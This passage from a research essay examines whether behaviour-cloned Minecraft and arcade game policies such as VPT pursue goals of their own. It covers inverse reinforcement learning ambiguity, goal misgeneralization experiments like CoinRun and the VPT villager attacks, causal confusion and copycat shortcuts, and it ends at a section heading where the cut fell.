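People have also rated a policy built on VPT. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2022 MineRL BASALT competition, in which teams built agents for four Minecraft tasks that are hard to score automatically: finding a cave, making and photographing a waterfall, penning a pair of animals beside a village house, and building a new house in the style of the village. The organizers supplied a baseline, which they made by training VPT further on recordings of people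 doing these tasks.

*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) released 3,049 comparisons of Minecraft players, made by 65 paid online judges who had passed a quiz on the game. Each comparison showed two players attempting the same task from the same starting point. The judge answered specific questions, including "Which player seemed more human-like (rather than a bot or computer player)?", and then chose the better player overall. The paper reports that no algorithm beat the two human experts on any of the questions. On overall success, where the average is zero, the experts scored 2.43 and 2.17, the best algorithm 0.73, the VPT baseline −0.32, and an agent acting at random −1.35.

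Such scores reveal little about goals, as the methods behind the top entries show. The winning entry used a version of VPT to walk around, image detectors to find its targets, and hand-written scripts to build the walls of the house. The second-place entry searched recordings of people for the moment most like the present one and copied the actions that followed, for up to 128 steps, before searching again. It worked like a small version of Block's table, and it scored 0.13, above the VPT baseline. If any goals shaped its moves, they were those of the people in the recordings.

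Judges may also confuse being human with being good at the task. One wrote that a player "did nothing and still behaved like a bot". But human players often do nothing too, as the idle frames in the VPT recordings show.

A cloned policy is trained to match what people do, so judges could do no better than guess whether a perfect clone was human, whatever was going on inside it. A perfect rating would therefore confirm that the training had worked, but it would not show how the policy produces the match.

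### Many goals fit the same behavior

Judges see a few minutes of video, but even an observer who knew exactly what a policy would do in every situation that can arise in its world could not identify the reward it is pursuing from that behavior alone. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) shows that many rewards explain the same behavior. This is a basic obstacle for inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work backwards from an agent's behavior to its reward.

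Assume that the agent is perfectly rational. A reward $R$ then explains its policy $\pi$ if the policy never has a better option:

$$Q_R(s, \pi(s)) \ge Q_R(s, a) \quad \text{for every situation } s \text{ and action } a$$

Here $Q_R(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and follows its policy from then on. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies this condition, because every option is then equally good. If two rewards satisfy it, so does their sum. For example, suppose a Minecraft player gathers wood, makes a crafting table and then makes a pickaxe. A reward for the pickaxe alone explains these actions, since she needs the wood and the table to make it. A reward for the pickaxe plus smaller rewards for the wood and the table also explains them, and so might a reward for the stone she could later dig with the pickaxe.

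The same ambiguity arises in videos of people. Huang, Chao and colleagues (2019), in *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning*, describe a person who moves a cracker box into the storage area of a kitchen and then puts a bowl on the stove. She may have wanted the box in storage, or she may only have wanted it out of the bowl's way. Their method compares how efficiently the movement served each goal. For a movement $\xi$ that achieved both, the comparison comes down to

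$$P(\xi \mid g) \propto \exp\big(C^*(g) - C(\xi)\big)$$

where $C(\xi)$ is the cost of the movement she made and $C^*(g)$ is the cost of the cheapest movement that would have achieved goal $g$. Suppose, with made-up costs, that her movement cost 5, that the cheapest way into storage also cost 5, and that she could have cleared the bowl's path for 2. The expression is then 1 for storage and $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05, for clearing the path. She went further than she needed to if the box was only in the way, so she probably wanted it in storage.

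Huang and colleagues tested the method on 96 videos and found that this reasoning improved the success rate by over 20 percent. It works because people in demonstrations move fairly efficiently and, the researchers assume, want to make their goal clear to viewers. An observer has little reason to assume either about a cloned policy. It is not demonstrating anything to anyone, and a detour on its way to a tree may come from a small error that led to others.

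Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who does not know how rational an agent is. They split the agent into a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward into behavior and contains all of the agent's skills, biases and confusions. A planner and reward together explain a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. They show that for any policy and any reward, some planner explains the policy when paired with that reward. For example, if a man gathers wood all day, an observer can maintain that he hates wood, as long as she also maintains that he is very bad at avoiding it.

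Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits, is not enough to rule out contrived explanations like this one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that writes it down. They construct three absurd pairs that fit any policy and are almost as simple as any explanation can be.

On the perfectly rational reading, the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward $R_\pi$ is 1 for whatever the policy does in each situation and 0 for everything else. A policy that chops down a tree and then walks into a lake therefore wanted to do both. On the indifferent reading, the planner $p_\pi$ produces the policy's behavior whatever the reward is, and the reward is zero everywhere, so the policy wants nothing. On the anti-rational reading, the planner always takes the action with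 the lowest reward, and the reward is $-R_\pi$, so the policy always does what it hates most.

These readings are simple because every explanation of a policy already contains the policy. If a program can write down some planner and reward, it needs only a few more lines to apply one to the other, which produces the policy, and a few more to turn the policy into one of the three absurd pairs. For the indifferent pair, this means that

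$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program, $(p, R)$ is any pair that explains the policy, and $c$ is small in any ordinary programming language. The same bound holds for the perfectly rational and the anti-rational pairs. A sensible explanation, such as that the policy wants wood but is clumsy, can therefore beat them by only a small margin.

Armstrong and Mindermann think the sensible explanation of a human being's behavior would be a good deal longer than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify how each human bias works in each case, including why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They support this conjecture with examples but do not claim to have proved it. They do prove that any sensible pair of planner and reward has a mirror image of about the same length, in which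 both are reversed and the agent dislikes everything it seemed to like.

Nevertheless, people manage to work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which desires and mistakes are plausible, which they call normative assumptions, and that people cannot have learned these from observation alone. Someone who watches the VPT policy hunt a pig and concludes that it wants food is applying the assumptions she uses for people. She has some independent reason to apply them to people, who have bodies and needs like hers, but her reason for applying them to the policy is mostly that it behaves like a person, as developers trained it to do.

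Methods that infer goals successfully have to build in assumptions of this kind. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of a man who always takes the route through a park when he goes to the grocery store. If he sets out in the other direction, he is probably going to work, even if that way to the store is just as fast. The method clones a separate policy from demonstrations of each possible goal, then checks which policy best matches the new behavior. In tests on imperfect paths through a small grid with six possible destinations, the version that used behavioral cloning scored 0.84 out of 1 when 30 percent of a path was visible, and a method that assumes near-optimal behavior scored 0.57.

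The method of Elhadad and colleagues needs a fixed list of candidate goals and demonstrations of an agent pursuing each one. An experimenter applying it to the VPT policy has no recordings in which the policy is known to want wood. She could instead use recordings of people who want wood, but the method would show only which people the policy resembles most.

### A clone of many players

The results so far treat the observed behavior as that of a single agent, but the VPT policy learned from a great many people who wanted different things. Suppose that there are several kinds of player, that a share $P(i \mid h)$ of the players who reach situation $h$ are of kind $i$, and that players of this kind take action $a$ with probability $\pi_i(a \mid h)$. The ideal clone matches the players' frequencies, so it takes the action with probability

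$$\pi(a \mid h) = \sum_i P(i \mid h)\, \pi_i(a \mid h), \qquad P(i \mid h) = \frac{P(i)\,P(h \mid i)}{\sum_j P(j)\,P(h \mid j)}$$

where $P(i)$ is the share of all players who are of kind $i$. Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, use the first equation for a clone of several experts whose recordings do not show which expert was acting. The second equation is Bayes' rule, which says how common each kind of player is among those who end up in this situation.

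For example, suppose that 70 percent of players gather wood and turn left at a certain fork with probability 0.9, and that the other 30 percent explore caves and turn left with probability 0.2. The clone turns left with probability

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.69$$

Now suppose that the player at the fork is holding a pickaxe, which 10 percent of gatherers and 80 percent of explorers would be doing. Gatherers with a pickaxe make up $0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.07$ of all players and explorers with one make up $0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.24$. This means that only $0.07 / 0.31$, or about 23 percent, of the players with a pickaxe are gatherers. If the pickaxe has no effect on how either group turns, the clone now turns left with probability

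$$0.23 \times 0.9 + 0.77 \times 0.2 \approx 0.36$$

In the example, the policy turns left less often once it has a pickaxe because fewer of the players holding a pickaxe are gatherers. The gatherers still turn left nine times out of ten, and no player changed their mind. An onlooker might mistake this for the policy losing interest in wood.

All three hypotheses can account for this drop. A policy that models players would infer from the pickaxe that it is probably continuing an explorer's game. A policy that has only learned cues could have learned to associate pickaxes with turning right. A policy with goals of its own might want wood until it has good tools and then want to explore. Training would push all three toward 0.36, the value in the recordings, so the number alone is not enough to tell which hypothesis is correct.

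A policy cloned from several people with clear goals can also behave in a way that serves none of those goals. Zhan and colleagues showed this on a ten-by-ten grid where an agent loses one point for every step it takes to reach a corner. They trained two experts to reach the corner reasonably quickly while also making a clone of the pair as slow as possible. The experts lost about 15 points on average, while their clone lost about 45, even with a million steps of training data. The clone's only input is the current square, which doesn't identify which expert to follow, so it keeps switching between them. Zhan and colleagues designed the experts to cause this, and mixing ordinary players would presumably slow a clone much less.

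A policy that remembers earlier frames can avoid the problem. Suppose the clone in the Minecraft example turns left at the first fork, without a pickaxe, and then reaches a second fork of the same kind. Among players who turned left, $0.63 / 0.69$, or about 91 percent, are gatherers, so the clone turns left again with probability about 0.84. After three left turns in a row, the probability of another is almost equal to a gatherer's 0.9. The clone's behavior now looks like that of a player who has decided to collect wood.

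The players had a goal before they turned. The clone may have had no goal when it reached the first fork, and its left turn, which was partly chance, then made it act like a gatherer for the rest of the game. A thousand runs of the clone would still contain the same proportion and the same streaks of left turns as a thousand games by people who had decided what to do before they started. More footage of this kind would therefore not help an observer tell whether the policy had a settled goal from the start or inferred one from its own earlier moves.

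Some researchers have responded by making the player's intention an explicit part of the policy. In *IDIL*, Seo (2024) notes that experts pursue the same task with different intentions and sometimes change them partway through. The algorithm estimates the intention behind each stretch of a demonstration and uses the estimates to learn a policy that depends on the current intention. Seo reports that it infers intentions better than recent alternatives. An experimenter could at least inspect and change the intention in such a policy. However, the estimated intentions are still guesses based on behavior, so the ambiguity Ng and Russell described applies to them too.

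### What changing the world adds

An experimenter can learn more by intervening. In the recordings, a pickaxe is a sign of an explorer because the players chose whether to make one. Suppose the experimenter instead gives every player a pickaxe at the fork. Seven in ten players are still gatherers, so if a free pickaxe doesn't change what people want, 69 percent of all players turn left. The clone turns left only 36 percent of the time, because the people with pickaxes in its videos were mostly explorers. The clone and the players behaved identically in the recordings, but they differ by 33 percentage points after this small intervention. In a real game, a free pickaxe might tempt some gatherers to go mining, so the experimenter would have to measure how people respond.

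Changing the rules of the world also narrows down the possible rewards. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh studied this in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). As Armstrong and Mindermann summarize the result, an observer who sees the best policy for the same reward under every possible set of rules can work out that reward, except for its scale and a constant added everywhere. Neither affects what the agent prefers. For example, if the experimenter lets players make a pickaxe without wood, a player who only wanted the pickaxe will stop chopping down trees, while one who also likes having wood may continue.

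This requires the agent to act optimally in all of those worlds. Without that assumption, Armstrong and Mindermann's problem comes back, because one can always say that the agent wants something else and plans badly. But interventions still help separate the sensible explanations from most of the absurd ones. The perfectly rational and the indifferent readings are effectively lists of what the policy did in the original world. If trees stop giving wood but everything looks the same, these readings predict that the policy will keep doing what it did, while the explanation that it wants wood predicts that it will eventually do something else.

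Someone could write a new list after seeing the result, but a list that never predicts anything in advance is not much use. It is harder to rule out an explanation that takes a sensible one and reverses both what the agent wants and whether it tries to bring that about. The two reversals cancel out, so both explanations make the same predictions in every world. Only a convention that an agent generally tries to bring about what it wants can rule out the reversed one. Relying on this convention does little harm if the question is what the policy will do next.

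In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues propose, roughly, that an agent is a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions affected the world differently. A thermostat rewired so that its "on" signal starts a cooler instead of a heater will keep signaling "on" as the room gets colder, so the thermostat by itself doesn't qualify. But if its designer had known about the wiring, she would have built it to signal "on" when the room was too warm. The thermostat and its design process together do adapt, so whether a system counts as an agent depends on what one includes in it.

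The same issue arises with a frozen policy, one whose weights no longer change. Suppose again that trunks break but drop no logs. Until the first trunk breaks, the frames look the same as in the ordinary game, so the policy assigns the same probabilities to its actions as it would there. It cannot adapt at that point, but neither could a person who had not been told about the change. After a few trunks have dropped nothing, the frames do look different. A policy with a long enough memory could then give up on trees, while a policy like NitroGen, which acts on a single frame, could respond only to something still on the screen, such as an empty inventory.

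One could instead include the training process in the system, as with the thermostat's designer. Suppose developers record new videos in the game with barren trunks. The players will soon learn to leave trees alone, and a policy cloned from these videos will do the same, but only because the players adapted. If the developers instead keep the old videos and change only the game in which the policy will later play, training will produce exactly the same policy as before, because the cloning loss does not depend on the results of the policy's own actions. An agent trained in the altered game with a reward for wood would learn a different policy, since hitting trunks would never be rewarded. The training process therefore adapts only if it includes the people in the videos.

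A better way to find out whether the finished policy has a goal is to keep its weights frozen and see whether it changes course after it has seen its actions fail. Some policies could pass this test without having a goal of their own. People in gameplay videos often try something else when an action doesn't work, so a good predictor of people should do the same. It would give up on trunks that yield nothing because a player would. Adapting to new effects is therefore evidence that something in the policy's computation takes account of what its actions achieve, but it doesn't show whether the aim is the policy's own or one it has attributed to a player.

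Failing the test would be ambiguous too. A policy that keeps hitting barren trunks may have no goal, or it may have the goal of getting wood but be unable to tell from the frames it remembers that trunks no longer supply it. The experimenter could check this by looking at how the policy handles failures that do occur in the videos, such as an axe that breaks halfway through a trunk. If it switches tools or makes a new axe, it can evidently notice and respond to some failures, so a general inability to do so would not explain why it keeps hitting barren trunks.

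## Tests in situations the videos did not contain

To decide which of two goals a policy has, an experimenter needs a situation in which the goals call for different acts. Ordinary play seldom provides one. In Minecraft, a policy that wants logs and a policy that wants to hit brown columns under green leaves will both walk up to an oak and hold down the mouse button. Seeing the policy take action $a$ in situation $s$ changes the odds between goals $G_1$ and $G_2$ by the factor

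$$\frac{P(a \mid s, G_1)}{P(a \mid s, G_2)}$$

which is about 1 wherever the goals recommend the same thing. The experimenter therefore has to build a scene in which the factor is far from 1, such as one with a brown column that contains no wood.

The policy must also stay competent in that scene, because an agent that spins on the spot gives no evidence of its goal.

### The coin at the end of the level

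In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran tests of this kind on agents that had learned simple arcade-style games from reward. They use "goal misgeneralization" to mean that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues something other than the goal its developers intended. An agent that stops doing anything sensible has a capability failure instead.

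In CoinRun, one of the games Langosco and colleagues used, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. Software generated the levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorizing a route. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the far end.

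Moving right had earned the full reward in every training level, so training did not favor pursuing the coin over simply moving right. The agent might also have been heading for the wall, but further experiments by Langosco and colleagues favored "move right" as the explanation. They also found that the part of the agent that chooses actions had learned a different proxy from the part that estimates future reward, so even one small agent need not have a single goal.

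The agent did not ignore the coin completely. Langosco and colleagues' trained agent missed the coin somewhat less often than they estimated an agent would miss an invisible one. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, also found a small advantage for a trained agent, 3.63 percent, but suggests that it may come only from skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it. Rohin Shah and others repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere. But in a maze game where the agent looked for cheese in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large region before the agent stopped using the corner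 as a guide.

Two of their other tests resemble situations in Minecraft. In one, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time, so it had learned to follow the color rather than the shape. In the other, the agent collected keys to open chests and earned reward only for the chests. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the mazes instead had twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. Wood in Minecraft is like the keys because players mostly gather it to make something else. A policy that valued wood for itself would look normal until it had more wood than it could use.

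Running to the right might not require a goal at all, because a rule such as "hold the right key and jump when something is in the way" would produce much the same behavior. To decide such cases, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes:

$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

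The first number averages over possible rewards $R$ that the agent might pursue, and the second over possible "devices" $d$, which are fixed policies that pursue nothing. The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each reward or device was beforehand. Under this definition, the agent is goal-directed if the first number is larger. The definition was checked in a small grid world.

Whether an agent looks goal-directed can depend heavily on the prior weights. In a hypothetical case, an agent with four possible moves crosses open ground by moving right ten times. Suppose there are 100 equally plausible rewards, and the reward for reaching the right edge gives this path a probability of 0.1. The reward explanation then gives the path a probability of at least $0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001$. There are $4^{10}$, or about a million, fixed lists of ten moves. If all are equally plausible, the device explanation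 gives the path a probability of only about one in a million, so the agent looks goal-directed. But if the experimenter gives the simple rule "always move right" a weight of 0.01, that probability rises to about 0.01, and the device explanation becomes the better one. Walls that force detours would help distinguish the two explanations, because an agent following the simple rule would get stuck at the first wall.

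These agents learned from reward, but the same ambiguity would arise in cloning. If the players in every recorded level run right and take the coin at the end, a network that looks for coins and a network that runs right fit the recordings equally well. The CoinRun result shows that success in training, even on many different levels, isn't enough to tell which of two goals an agent would pursue when they conflict. By itself, the result doesn't favor the explanation that agents internalize goals over the explanation that they learn responses to cues.

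### Putting VPT in unfamiliar scenes

*Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports similar experiments on a version of VPT with 250 million parameters. After learning from the videos, this network was trained by reinforcement learning for over 230,000 hours of game time, with a diamond pickaxe as the final objective. As a result, its play is very consistent. It goes to the nearest tree, chops four logs and makes progressively better tools, reaching an iron pickaxe in about 80 percent of episodes, diamonds in 20 percent and the diamond pickaxe in 2 percent. Any goal it appears to have could come from the reward as easily as from the people in the videos.

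The researchers first gave the agent an iron pickaxe and placed it in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore. Mining the ore earns 20 times as much reward, but the agent normally begins an episode with a tree. It chose the tree on one run and the ore on the next. Two runs are far too few to reveal a preference, since this result is compatible with a policy that chooses the tree anywhere from about 1 to 99 percent of the time.

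In the next experiment, the agent started with enough logs to make a crafting table. In most episodes, it used them for crafting and carried on with its task. On the first try, however, it ran around, opened its inventory, picked up the logs with the mouse, dropped them and went to find trees. It seemed attached to chopping and unaware of what logs are for, but the researchers needed over 500 episodes to record this behavior again on video.

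The agent's usual behavior is better evidence about its goals than its strange behavior. An agent that wants logs should stop working for them once it has them. This one mostly did, which counts against a fixed routine of chopping trees first. But the agent's screen shows what it is carrying, so a policy that has learned to open the crafting menu when it sees logs there would do the same. So would a model that predicts what players do, because a player who already has logs makes something from them.

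#### The villager under the leaves

Vision models often recognize objects by unreliable features, and Jucys and colleagues suspected that VPT might recognize trees this way. Minecraft has computer-controlled villagers, some of whom wear brown clothes. When villagers stood under leaves, the agent sometimes attacked them, but they quickly ran away and it stopped attacking. The researchers then kept a villager in place with four invisible blocks around it and put leaves and logs above it. In roughly 30 percent of episodes, the agent punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches.

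When one such villager stood to the left and another the same distance to the right, the agent went to each in about half of roughly 100 runs. In several runs it ignored both and ran to some trees further off, and in one it turned around and left. The starting scene was the same in every run, so the differences came from chance.

As a simple remedy, the researchers also let the agent attack only when the network gave the attack a probability of at least 99 percent. In this trial the agent left the villager alone and stopped swinging at the air. It chopped a tree and made a wooden pickaxe, but then got stuck trying to dig down through the grass and could not finish its task. The filter removed the worst behavior but did not improve the agent's judgment of what to attack. A person who avoids hitting villagers can still dig through grass, because she tells the two apart by what they are rather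 than by how sure she is about attacking.

#### A misperceived tree or a misgeneralized goal

Jucys and colleagues call the killing a case of goal misgeneralization, but they also say the agent mistook the villager for a tree trunk. These are different explanations. If the agent mistook the villager for a trunk, it may have had exactly the goal its developers rewarded, which was to get logs for tools. This would be closer to what Langosco and colleagues call a capability failure. If the agent's goal had misgeneralized, it was pursuing something other than logs, such as hitting anything upright and brown under leaves, and recognizing the villager would not have stopped it.

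Several details suggest that the agent mistook the villager for a tree. In one episode, it attacked the villager and then opened its inventory, which was empty. It normally checks its inventory after attacking a tree. In another, it punched the villager for about three seconds and then looked up to chop the logs above. The researchers also found no clear boundary between the villager and the tree in the image features from one of the network's early layers.

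But the network did not treat the villager exactly like a tree. In front of a real tree, it often gives the attack a probability above 99.99 percent. The 99 percent threshold stopped it from attacking the villager, so the probability must have been lower there. The network may have detected a difference, but too weakly to prevent the attack without the threshold.

An experimenter could separate the two diagnoses by letting the agent see the villager walk to its place under the leaves and stop there. The agent remembers about six seconds, so it would still have the walk in memory, which would distinguish the villager from a trunk. If the problem is recognition, the killings should become much rarer. If they continue at the same rate, the agent was probably not trying to get logs. About 60 episodes in each condition would usually be enough to detect a fall in the killing rate from 30 to 10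 percent. At the 15 minutes per run that Jucys and colleagues report, the two conditions together would take about 30 hours of processor time.

A column of brown wool under leaves would be a useful control because it contains no logs and does not look like a person. The experimenter should also run every scene on the network from before reinforcement learning. If the pretrained network leaves the villager alone and the rewarded one attacks it, the attack did not come from imitating the videos.

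Until someone does this, the villager result is compatible with all three hypotheses. A policy with its own goal of getting wood would attack a villager that it mistook for a tree, and so would a predictor that made the same mistake, because a player would chop a tree. The cue-response hypothesis requires the fewest assumptions, because the agent doesn't have to know what a tree is for. The result is much stronger evidence against the claim that the agent resembles people in general. A player can easily tell a villager from a tree, and nothing in the agent's ordinary play suggested that the agent could not.

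Jucys and colleagues studied only one trained network, and they expect that retraining it from a different random start could change how it reacts to the villager. They also briefly tried STEVE-1, an agent built on VPT that follows written commands. When they told it to chop trees in a village, it ran to a house and spent several minutes destroying it. This may have been a sensible way to get wood, since houses in Minecraft villages often contain logs. The agent may also have failed to understand the word "tree", or had the same confusion about what a tree looks like.

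### Shortcuts that work on the recordings

A network trained by imitation can also learn to act on the wrong cue, even when the recordings contain everything needed to learn the right one. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings of a person. The network can see the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. It learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the driver's recorded actions very well because people keep braking for many frames in a row. When the network drives, it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking begins. A network that can't see the dashboard has to rely on other cues, such as a pedestrian in the road, and it drives well.

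The researchers call this causal misidentification, because the network takes an effect of braking for its cause. More information can make such a policy worse. They showed this in several simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the player's previous action to what the network saw, for example as a small number in the corner of the screen. The networks with this information predicted the recorded actions nearly perfectly, but they needed many more recordings to perform as well as the networks without it, or never did. In Pong, the network that saw the number predicted the actions in new recordings better than the network that did not, but it played worse.

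The paper also reproduces results from another group that trained networks to drive in the game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's recent path predicted human driving better than one that did not, but it drove only about half as far and had almost twice as many collisions.

A network could avoid the mistake if its training data showed that the driver ignores the light when someone else switches it on or off. Recordings never show this, because in them the light changes only when she presses or releases the brake. De Haan and colleagues therefore train one network to act on any subset of the available cues, then find the right subset by asking an expert what to do in selected situations or by letting the network act and scoring the results. Both methods need information that a fixed collection of videos doesn't contain.

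Causal confusion is hard to notice in a policy that learns from pictures, because nobody has listed the cues it could use. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which a bowl always stands next to the cup. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, and would then grasp the cup every time until someone moves the bowl. *GABRIL* (2025) also trains the network on recordings of where people look, which should make it harder for the network to rely on things they never looked at. Ordinary gameplay videos don't record where the player looked.

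#### Copying the last action

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, studied what they consider the most common version of the problem. Suppose a driver waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. A policy that always repeats her previous action predicts every frame correctly except the one in which she starts to move. If that policy controls the car, the car never moves. They call this the copycat problem, and expect it when people's actions change slowly and the network can infer the previous action from its input.

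To look for it, they cloned expert controllers for six simulated robots, giving each clone the two latest observations. They trained a separate small network to predict each action from the previous nine. In all six tasks, the clone was easier to predict than its expert. For a humanoid robot, the prediction error was 0.018 for the clone and 0.69 for the expert. The clones that were most predictable relative to their experts also tended to perform the worst. One walking robot fell because its right knee kept repeating the same movement, and some clones of a running robot never started to move. Their remedy trains the network to discard information about the previous action that doesn't help predict the next one, and it improved performance across a range of tasks.

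People tend to take persistence as a sign of a goal. A Minecraft policy that walks steadily toward a village looks as if it wants to get there, but a policy that had only learned to repeat its previous action would walk just as steadily, and would keep going the same way if someone moved the village. The VPT policy could learn to copy in this way even though it receives only frames, because the previous action is often visible in the difference between two frames.

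ByteDance's team adjusted the training loss to discourage copying in *Game-TARS*. If the action at time $t$ is the $k$th in a row of identical actions, its loss counts with weight

$$\omega_t = \gamma^{k-1}, \qquad \gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A new action counts in full, its first repetition counts half, the next a quarter, and so on. If a player holds a key for 20 frames, the frame in which she pressed it gets one twentieth of the total weight in the ordinary loss. With the new weights, which add up to almost 2, it gets about half. The team argues that this is better than deleting all idle frames, as Baker and colleagues did for VPT, because a player sometimes needs to wait.

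The change has a cost that matters here. The ordinary cloning loss is lowest when the policy's probabilities match the players', but this one is lowest when each probability is proportional to the players' probability times the weight. Suppose that players who have held a key for four frames hold it for a fifth 90 percent of the time. The fifth frame has a weight of $1/16$, so an ideal learner holds the key with probability

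$$\frac{0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{16}}{0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{16} + 0.1 \times 1} = 0.36$$

and lets go far more often than people do. The loss makes the policy pay more attention to the moments when players change their minds, and in return it no longer aims at exact resemblance. Actual networks fall short of the ideal, and later training can change the balance again.

### Whether scale removes the shortcuts

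Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, argue that larger networks and more data reduce the problem without any special remedy. Unlike the network in the paper's predecessor, *Pixels to Play*, this one receives the player's past actions as input. They report that this makes its play more humanlike, because it learns to hold keys for several frames before switching, as people do. The same input also strengthens the shortcut by making copying easier.

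They began with a toy version of the brake-light problem. The network receives five numbers: whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake light is on from the previous step, and three numbers of random noise. It learns to brake or not from recordings of perfect driving, in which an obstacle stays for several steps. Their measure of success is

$$c = \log p(\text{brake} \mid \text{obstacle, no light}) - \log p(\text{brake} \mid \text{light, no obstacle})$$

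A network that brakes with probability 0.99 for the obstacle and 0.01 for the light scores about 4.6, and one with these probabilities reversed scores about −4.6. The simplest network, with a single linear layer, could represent the correct rule but made no progress toward learning it. All the deeper networks learned roughly the correct rule, and those with more layers learned it faster.

They then looked for the same effect in game-playing networks with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on between 6 and 100 percent of about 7,000 hours of recorded play. No one can say exactly which parts of a game screen ought to matter, so they measured how much a network relies on the screen at all. They took 32 recorded sequences, replaced about half the frames in each with frames from another scene in the same game, and left the record of past actions unchanged. The score is

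$$\text{score}(f) = \sum_{b=1}^{32} \sum_{c=1}^{10} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(o_{b,c}, a_{b,c}) \,\|\, f(\tilde{o}_{b,c}, a_{b,c})\big)$$

where $o$ and $\tilde{o}$ are the original and altered frames, $a$ the past actions, and $f$ the network's predictions at the end of each tenth of a sequence. A network that only copies past actions scores zero, since its predictions don't change. The score rose with both the size of the network and the amount of data, except with the smallest data set of about 30 million frames. It even kept rising during training after a network had begun to overfit. The variation between measurements was tiny, on the order of 0.0001.

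This is good evidence that larger networks copy less, and it weakens one version of the cue-response hypothesis for large policies. But the score only measures how much the screen affects the predictions. It would be just as high for a policy that responds to a watermark as for one that responds to an enemy. A policy that attacks every brown column under leaves would also score high, because it relies completely on the screen. The score may also be higher for networks that make more confident predictions, because wrong frames shift a confident prediction further.

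Whether scale can remove a shortcut depends on what the recordings contain. In the toy problem, each obstacle appears one step before the light comes on, so every new obstacle gives the network a little evidence against the light. More data adds more of this evidence, and a better network makes better use of it. In the original *CoinRun* levels, by contrast, the coin is always at the end, so the agent still learned to go right after training on 100,000 different levels. Putting the coin elsewhere in 2 percent of levels helped more than any number of ordinary levels could. A villager standing still under leaves is presumably rare in Minecraft videos, so extra hours of ordinary play may do little to correct the mistake.

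### Which tests the newer policies have faced

The developers of the newer game policies mostly measured skill. Magne and colleagues built a benchmark for how well a policy carries over from one game to another. *Game-TARS* reports success rates in Minecraft and in games the agent had not seen. Yue and colleagues timed laps in a hovercraft game, counted hits in a simple shooter, and had people count faults such as walking into walls or moving in ways no human would. These tests can show that a policy has become more competent in an unfamiliar place, which a goal test requires, but they do not set two goals against each other.

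One observation by Yue and colleagues comes close to such a test. In a maze in Quake, the player has to press three red buttons to open a door. Without a written instruction, their policy often failed to press all three. They explain that it mainly imitates the paths of expert players, and skipping a button changes those paths only slightly. A player who wanted to open the door would still press every button. The failure is therefore evidence against an internalized goal of finishing the maze, although a policy that had this goal but did not understand the buttons would fail in the same way.

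*Game2Player* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares collections of gameplay and marks the recordings behind both VPT and NitroGen as having no instructions attached. Nobody knows for certain what those players were trying to do, so an experimenter who wants to test whether a policy has misgeneralized their goal has to guess it first. *Game2Player*'s own recordings show computer programs and AI models playing 568 web games, and each recording includes its task. The software reads progress from the game's internal state, such as how much iron the player has delivered.

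That makes the games convenient for testing the goals of video-trained policies. An experimenter could record people playing one of them with a known task, clone a policy from the recordings, then move the players' target and leave the rest of the screen unchanged. The game's output would show whether the policy followed the target.

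## Tests that change the policy's instructions or context

An experimenter can also test a policy's goals by changing only its input, while keeping the game and the network's weights fixed. This method is called conditioning. Text is especially useful because it can state a goal. If a policy chops trees when the text mentions wood and gathers seeds when it mentions seeds, at least part of its apparent goal comes from the text. If it chops trees regardless of the text, the goal may be the policy's own, or the text may have little influence on anything it does.

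### Giving VPT the player's own words

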